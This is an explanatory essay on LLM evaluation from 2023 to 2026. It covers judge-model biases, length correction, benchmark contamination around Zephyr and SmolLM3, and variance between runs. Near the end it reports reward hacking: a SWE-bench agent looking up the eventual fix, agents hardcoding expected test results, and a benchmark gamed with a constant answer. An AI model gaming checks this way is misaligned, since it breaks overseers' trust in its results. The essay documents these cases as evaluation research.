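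Other LLM judges have rated Zephyr less favorably than GPT-4 did. *Arena Learning* also includes a simulated arena with a language model in place of the voters, where Zephyr alpha trailed Llama2-Chat-70B by 161 points. In *Decentralized Arena* (2025), where language models grade one another, Zephyr-7B averaged 14.6, while even the smallest Llama 2 chat model averaged 20.4. Zephyr beat that model in four of the nine categories, and the 13B Llama scored slightly below the 7B one, so small gaps in this ranking don't mean much. Still, if LLM judges in general overrated models like Zephyr, it should have done better here. Its lead in October 2023 seems to have depended on using GPT-4 as the judge and on the 80 questions in that test.

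### Correcting for length

Arena voters have biases too. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated how much various features of an answer add to a model's rating, using Arena votes for people and the WildBench dataset for LLM judges. Length added 41 points on average with people and 48 with LLM judges. For comparison, 50 points separated the first and tenth models in the Arena. These averages understate how much more length affected the LLM judges, because answer lengths varied less in the WildBench data. For the same difference in length, the LLM judges' ratings shifted nearly twice as far as people's.

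On other features, people and LLM judges differed outright. Position was worth 3 points with people and 38 with LLM judges. Readable text gained 11 points with people and lost 4 with LLM judges, while repetition cost 5 points with people and gained 9 with LLM judges. (The two datasets also have different prompts, which may account for some of this.)

Dubois and colleagues built a correction for length into AlpacaEval. They worked with its second version, in which GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers and also acts as judge, giving a probability that the tested model's answer is better. They asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they modelled the judge's verdicts with a logistic regression:

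P(m beats b on prompt x) = σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x]

In this formula, m is the tested model, b is the baseline, and σ is the same function as in DPO. The θ terms represent the general quality of the two models. Δ is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this model. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. The last term accounts for prompts that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over the 805 prompts.

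Suppose a model has a quality difference of −0.5, a length coefficient φ of 1, and answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the prompt term, the judge would prefer it σ(−0.5 + 0.76) = 56% of the time. Removing the length term lowers this to σ(−0.5) = 38%, so the model would lose to the baseline more often than it wins.

The uncorrected test was easy to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. The correction narrowed this range to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

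Open models trained on preferences, the group Zephyr belongs to, fell furthest in the rankings. One Mistral model that the company Snorkel trained with DPO fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while GPT-4's June 2023 version, whose answers were less than half as long, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Dubois and colleagues thought this was consistent with open models having exploited the length bias. The paper's tables do not include Zephyr, so how much length added to its score is unknown.

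Extra length is sometimes useful, and the length correction then takes away credit the model deserved. The correction also doesn't always bring the ranking closer to human opinion. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares AlpacaEval 2 with Arena ratings that are themselves adjusted for style. The correction moved Yi-34B-Chat from 7th on the raw win rate to 14th, much closer to its 17th place with human voters. But it moved Llama-3.1-405B from 5th to 6th, further from its 2nd place with human voters.

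LMSYS, which ran the Arena, adjusted its ratings because it had reached a similar conclusion about its voters. In August 2024, it added length and style terms to the regression behind its rankings (LMSYS, 2024). The length term divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Researchers still use the AlpacaEval correction. For example, *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of DPO, reports win rates with and without it.

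### When the judge taught the model

The Zephyr report's other main caveat was that GPT-4 favours models trained on its output. The experiments in *Preference Leakage* closely resemble Zephyr's set-up. They use the same raw model, Mistral 7B, and 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the fine-tuned copies against each other on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

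The leakage score measures how much more each judge favours its own student than the other judge does. If GPT-4o prefers its student in 62% of comparisons and Gemini prefers that student in 38%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 24% above it. The score is the mean of this excess for the two students. It was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama.

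Both large scores involve Gemini, and a second set of students, built on Qwen 2.5 14B, produced the same pattern. One strongly biased judge can give a pair a high score, so Gemini may cause most of the effect. The score also uses no human verdicts, so a judge that is right about its student can look the same as a biased one. The result is good evidence that some judges heavily favour their students, but weaker evidence that GPT models do.

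Those figures are for SFT on the teacher's own answers, whereas Zephyr learned from GPT-4 mainly through DPO. In a setup closer to Zephyr's, the researchers trained students first on human-written conversations and then with DPO on pairs labelled by each teacher. Average leakage fell to 5.2%, which would give two otherwise equal models win rates of about 52.6% and 47.4%. The overlap may have been somewhat larger for Zephyr, because GPT-4 also wrote some of UltraFeedback's answers, whereas the students in this experiment learned from labels on sampled answers. Even so, overlap probably raised Zephyr's scores only modestly, and answer length looks like the bigger concern.

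Much of the bias seems to come from style. A small text classifier was 82.4% accurate at identifying which of three teacher models had trained the model that wrote an answer, compared with 33% for guessing. The judges themselves did little better than chance at recognising their students. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove the style but keep the content, leakage for the GPT and Gemini pair dropped from 17.5% to 9.0%.

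They also tried to reduce the bias on comparisons that humans had labeled. Changing the judge's instructions did not help, much as in the Hugging Face study of June 2023. Calibration, which estimates the bias on separate examples and adjusts the verdicts for it, cut the gap between errors favoring GPT-4's students and errors against them from 17.8 to 7.3.

### Cost and current reliability

Developers kept using judges despite these problems because they need many evaluations quickly. When Tunstall's team compared DPO with two related training methods in January 2024, it planned 60 training runs to cover two models, three loss functions and ten values of β. Grading them all on MT-Bench would take 9,600 ratings. At the prices and speeds that AlpacaEval's developers measured for comparisons, that many judgements would cost about $130 and take under four hours with GPT-4, but would cost about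 $2,900 and take nearly 100 hours with crowd workers. Dubois and colleagues similarly considered Chatbot Arena the best public evidence of human preference but too expensive to use during development.

A judge's bias towards its own answers also matters less when the models differ a lot. In the three-judge comparison by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave it 28.2%, but all three judges ranked the models in the same order. A bias of that size could easily reverse the order of two models as close as Zephyr and Llama2-Chat-70B.

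Judge models in 2026 have far less position bias than GPT-4 had, but deliberate cheating is a separate problem. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a model can earn a high score by giving the same irrelevant answer to every question.

LLM judges can also reduce the number of human votes needed for accurate ratings. Dekoninck and colleagues used LLM verdicts as a starting point for estimating Arena ratings, then added human votes. With 10,000 human votes, their estimates were as accurate as a standard rating system's would have been with 41% more votes.

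## Contamination and the move to checkable answers, 2023 to 2026

Tunstall and colleagues also reported Zephyr-7B's results on four tests that needed no judge, all from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Tunstall is one of the leaderboard's nine listed authors. ARC has grade-school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the next sentence in a description, MMLU has exam questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. All four are multiple-choice, and a script can mark them by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The team used these tests to check that fine-tuning hadn't damaged the base model's reasoning and truthfulness, and said the leaderboard did not directly measure conversational quality.

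The weakness of such tests is contamination, the "leakage" that Tunstall and Beeching noted on their slides. Anyone can download the questions, including people who collect training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes a less visible form of contamination, in which researchers send test questions to a company's model to evaluate it, and the company may then store the questions and train later models on them.

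In its guide to the benchmarks of 2025, Open Evals, a Hugging Face evaluation team, describes older reasoning tests, including ARC and HellaSwag, as too easy and as contaminated or saturated. A test is saturated when most models score so high that it no longer separates them. The team recommends the older tests only for pretraining and small experiments. Hugging Face revised the leaderboard in 2024 and later closed it.

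### TruthfulQA questions in Zephyr's training data

The table shows some of the academic scores from the Zephyr report.

| Model | Parameters | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7B | 62.03 | 84.52 | 61.44 | 57.44 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7B | 54.52 | 75.63 | 55.38 | 56.28 |
| Xwin-LM | 7B | 56.57 | 79.40 | 49.98 | 47.89 |
| Vicuna | 33B | 62.12 | 83.00 | 59.22 | 56.16 |
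| Llama2-Chat | 70B | 67.32 | 87.33 | 69.83 | 44.92 |
| Xwin-LM | 70B | 70.22 | 87.25 | 69.77 | 59.86 |

Zephyr beat every other 7B model on all four tests, but it beat Llama2-Chat-70B only on TruthfulQA. That result greatly narrows the gap between their averages. Zephyr trails by 1 point across all four tests (66.4 to 67.4), but by 5.5 points without TruthfulQA (69.3 to 74.8).

UltraFeedback, the preference data used to train Zephyr, contained TruthfulQA prompts. Argilla credits researchers at the Allen Institute for AI with pointing this out. It had already trained Notus, its own variant of Zephyr, on the same prompts, and it warned that the TruthfulQA scores of both models were "likely not accurate". Cui and colleagues, who created UltraFeedback, had searched for copied test questions, but the TruthfulQA prompts remained.

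Zephyr was trained on some of the test's questions, but probably not on its official answer options, because UltraFeedback's answers came from other language models.

Argilla did not measure how much this raised either score, which would have required a second model trained in the same way without the TruthfulQA prompts. Mistral-Instruct offers a rough comparison because it was built on the same raw model as Zephyr. It scored only 1.2 points lower on TruthfulQA and also beat Llama2-Chat-70B easily. The test has 817 questions, according to AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a Stanford page that preserves results from the leaderboard's first version. Each score therefore has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points, so Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct are effectively tied. Unless Mistral's training data had the same problem, Zephyr could probably have beaten Llama2-Chat-70B on this test without contamination.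 But the team ran the test to see whether fine-tuning had harmed truthfulness, and a contaminated score is poor evidence of that.

Other developers trained models on the copy of UltraFeedback that Zephyr's team had published. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, the Hugging Face user YodelJudo asked the makers of another model whether it had the same contamination and whether they would retrain it on clean data. By then, the Allen Institute and Argilla had published cleaned versions of the dataset.

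### Searching for copied questions

Tunstall also helped create NuminaMath, a dataset of maths problems with solutions. It overlaps with MATH, a widely used test made up of competition problems, so a model trained on NuminaMath may have seen some of the MATH problems before being tested on them. Lambert lists this overlap in the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, but doesn't say how many problems are shared. The Allen Institute's team found it while building its Tülu 3 models, along with overlaps between UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA and between a popular coding dataset and HumanEval.

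Tunstall is a co-author of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide to training language models. The playbook describes removing test questions from training data as essential, particularly when a language model wrote that data and may have produced text close to the test questions. It recommends n-gram matching, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens.

A script first standardizes the text, for example by converting it to lowercase and removing punctuation. With n = 8, it then cuts each test question into every possible run of eight words. The MT-Bench question about software spending begins "A tech startup invests $8000 in software development in the first year". These 12 words give five runs, the first being "a tech startup invests 8000 in software development". The script cuts each training example in the same way and deletes any that share a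 run with a test question.

A single shared run of tokens may be only a stock phrase, so a strict filter throws away some harmless examples. The Tülu 3 team looked for shared eight-token runs but counted a match only when runs from one training example covered more than half of a test question. It filtered or dropped datasets that overlapped with more than 2% of any test.

Rewording a question defeats this kind of search. Suppose a training example reads: "A young company spends $8,000 on programming in year one and half as much in year two. What is the total?" It shares no eight-word run with the MT-Bench question, but it is the same problem with the same answer. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines such duplicates in meaning and hypothesizes that larger training sets contain more text resembling the test questions, which accounts for part of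 the rapid rise in reasoning scores. If so, higher scores are weaker evidence that models can handle unfamiliar problems.

To deal with contamination, evaluators can rewrite a test with new numbers and see whether the scores fall, or keep the test private. Lambert also describes a surprising result from reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers. Researchers gave Qwen models random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, and the models' benchmark scores still improved. Lambert thinks only contamination of the base model can explain this. That may be too strong, since random rewards could also reinforce useful habits that a model already has. Either way, researchers can't attribute a gain to a training method if random rewards also produce it.

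### What SmolLM3 had to pass

The Playbook's main example is SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters. Hugging Face said in its July release post, *SmolLM3* (2025), that the model outperformed Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Users can switch between two modes by writing "/think" for long step-by-step reasoning or "/no_think" for a short answer.

The table lists the tests the team chose for post-training. Where the team used a smaller version during development, its size is in brackets. Avg@k means the average accuracy over k runs.

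| Test | What it covers | Prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | Competition maths | 30 | avg@64 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 268 (100) | avg@16 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 198 | avg@8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 | accuracy |
| MixEval Hard | Alignment with what users want | 1,000 | accuracy |
| BFCL v3 | Using software tools | 4,441 | mixed |
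| Global MMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 590,000 (6,400) | accuracy |
| GSMPlus | Altered school maths problems | 10,000 (2,400) | accuracy |
| RULER | Long documents | 6,500 | accuracy |

Scripts can mark almost all of this. An AIME answer is a whole number, a LiveCodeBench program either passes its tests or fails, and GPQA Diamond is multiple choice. MixEval Hard is the exception because some of its questions, which come from existing benchmarks and have known answers, call for a free-form reply, and a judge model decides whether that reply matches the reference answer. This is a much narrower task than grading helpfulness from 1 to 10, and Zheng and colleagues' maths trials with reference solutions suggest that judges do it better.

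The training data had also changed. For SmolLM3's reasoning mode, Hugging Face used a large Qwen model's answers as the preferred ones and a very small Qwen model's answers as the rejected ones. No judge rated them, which mostly removes the overlap between judge and teacher that complicated Zephyr's results, but the method assumes that the larger model's answer is always better.

The suite has some protection against overfitting. GSMPlus changes the problems in GSM8K to test whether a model can still solve them. The team used one version of LiveCodeBench during development and a newer one for the final release. Most of the other tests both guided the training and appeared in the final results. Open Evals calls such results slightly biased, because the developers have already steered the model towards those tests. Zephyr had the same problem when the team used MT-Bench to choose the number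 of epochs.

SmolLM3's IFEval score needs particular care because nearly a third of the examples in the model's first training mixture came from a Tülu 3 instruction-following dataset. Preference training on similar prompts then raised the score by another 15 to 20 points. The team rightly called these gains "in-domain", since the model got better at the kind of instruction it was trained on. The gains are weaker evidence of how well it handles requests that a script can't check.

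### Why one run is not enough

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same model can get a different score each time it takes a test. This matters most when the test is short. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of n problems, and takes the test k times, the standard error of its average score is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / (n × k))

AIME25 has 30 problems, so accuracy measured in one run has a standard error of 8.4 percentage points. Averaging 64 runs reduces it to about 1 point. If a change to the training data raised true accuracy from 30% to 35%, one run of each model would not reveal the improvement, because the standard error on the difference would be about 12 points. With 64 runs each, that error would fall to about 1.5 points and the improvement would probably show.

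Avg@4 differs from pass@k, another common measure, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model had a 30% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, its avg@4 would be about 30% and its pass@4 would be 76%.

The formula gives the worst case, because it treats every problem as equally hard. A model that always solves the same nine problems and always fails the other 21 would score exactly 30% on every run. Lambert reports measurements from the development of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, where each of 14 models was evaluated three times on each test. The standard deviation was 0.54 points for AIME 2024 averaged over 32 runs, well under the 1.5 that the formula gives at 30% accuracy. It was 1.48 for GPQA, 1.24 for a version of AlpacaEval and 0.88 for IFEval. Lambert's rule of thumb is that a one-point gap between the scores two companies announce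 is noise.

Repeated runs also can't make up for a small number of problems. The model that always solves the same nine problems might solve five or 13 of the 30 in another contest, and repeating the first set wouldn't reveal this. Comparisons between models are less affected, since both models attempt the same problems.

### Faults that didn't show in the scores

SmolLM3's scores looked fine after the first training runs, but when the team chatted with the model, which they call vibe testing, it ignored requests to play characters such as a pirate. Such requests go in the system message, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. A bug in Hugging Face's data-processing code had deleted that message from every training example. Nearly two thirds of the examples came from SystemChats, a dataset that defines all its characters in the system message, so the model had trained on thousands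 of conversations in which the assistant spoke as a vampire or a pirate without the instructions that explained why. The model tended to switch character at random in the middle of a conversation.

The scores did not change when the team fixed the bug, presumably because none of the tests depended on the system message. But the model had been broken for anyone who wanted the assistant to play a role. Vibe testing had caught a similar fault in an earlier SmolLM model, which answered greetings like "How are you?" with equations because its training data contained so much science.

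Zephyr's training data had a fault that did not show in its benchmark scores. The Zephyr report describes choosing the answer with the highest mean rating, but Argilla found that the data used a separate overall score. In hundreds of cases that score was 10 out of 10 although GPT-4's written critique was highly negative. Argilla used the mean ratings instead, which changed the preferred answer in about half of the pairs, and trained Notus on the result. Notus scored 0.04 lower than Zephyr on MT-Bench and 0.82 points higher on AlpacaEval. Argilla presented the AlpacaEval result as a win, but the gap is smaller than Zephyr's standard error alone. Many of the changed pairs may have contained two good answers, but it is still surprising that changing so many labels made so little difference to GPT-4's grades.

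A team that wants to catch such faults can write its own tests. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face built one that switches between "/think" and "/no_think" during a conversation and checks whether the model reasons when told to. The first version of the model failed badly after the opening turn, but improved dramatically after the team generated similar conversations and trained it on them. The new data was based on the same benchmark as the test, so this gain is also in-domain, but the test covered exactly what users would need.

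Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, uses its visitors' votes to do roughly what vibe testing does, but at scale. The Playbook treats such votes as weak evidence because it says they favour "sycophancy and flowery speech" over usefulness, though it gives no figures. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that Arena voters did reward length, though less than LLM judges did, which supports part of the complaint. The Playbook's position is quite a change from Tunstall and Beeching's earlier slides, which listed the Arena as the human evaluation without any such warning.

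The Playbook admits that the work was untidy. Its post-training chapter opens with a joking quotation from Tunstall, described as an "optimistic LLM expert", who expects a first fine-tuned model within a day of the end of pretraining. In practice the team started training before many of the tests were ready, and RULER arrived only a few days before the release. The Playbook calls this a mistake. Tunstall returned to the theme in the abstract for his August 2026 CERN lecture, which says that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper", though it does not discuss evaluation.

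### Longer answers again

Training on checkable answers again led to unwanted behaviour. After SmolLM3's release, the team tried reinforcement learning on its short-answer mode, rewarding correct answers to maths problems with verified solutions. The model's scores rose, but its answers grew far longer, and it began to write "Wait" and recheck sums that were already right. Before this training, the median answer to an AIME25 problem was about 2,000 tokens in the short mode and 16,000 in the long one. Hugging Face found that the short mode had become very similar to the long one and called this a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers don't want.

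GPT-4 had tended to rate long answers higher whether or not they were better. Here the extra length helped the model get more answers right, so the accuracy score was correct, but it didn't measure whether the model had followed the user's request for a short answer. The same issue affects comparisons between companies because, as Lambert points out, models can score higher by using more tokens, and published results rarely control for this.

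A script also has to find the answer before checking it. Models trained on NuminaMath learn to put the final answer in a box, while those trained on another maths dataset learn to write "The answer is:" before it. Lambert warns that training on both can be worse than training on either alone. A mismatch in format can lower a score from 60% to almost zero.

Some agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, have begun to exploit the checks used to grade them. On SWE-bench, where a model has to repair bugs in real software, one open model searched the project's history for the eventual fix in 24% of its attempts. Other agents have written the expected test results straight into the code, so the tests pass even though the bug may still be there.
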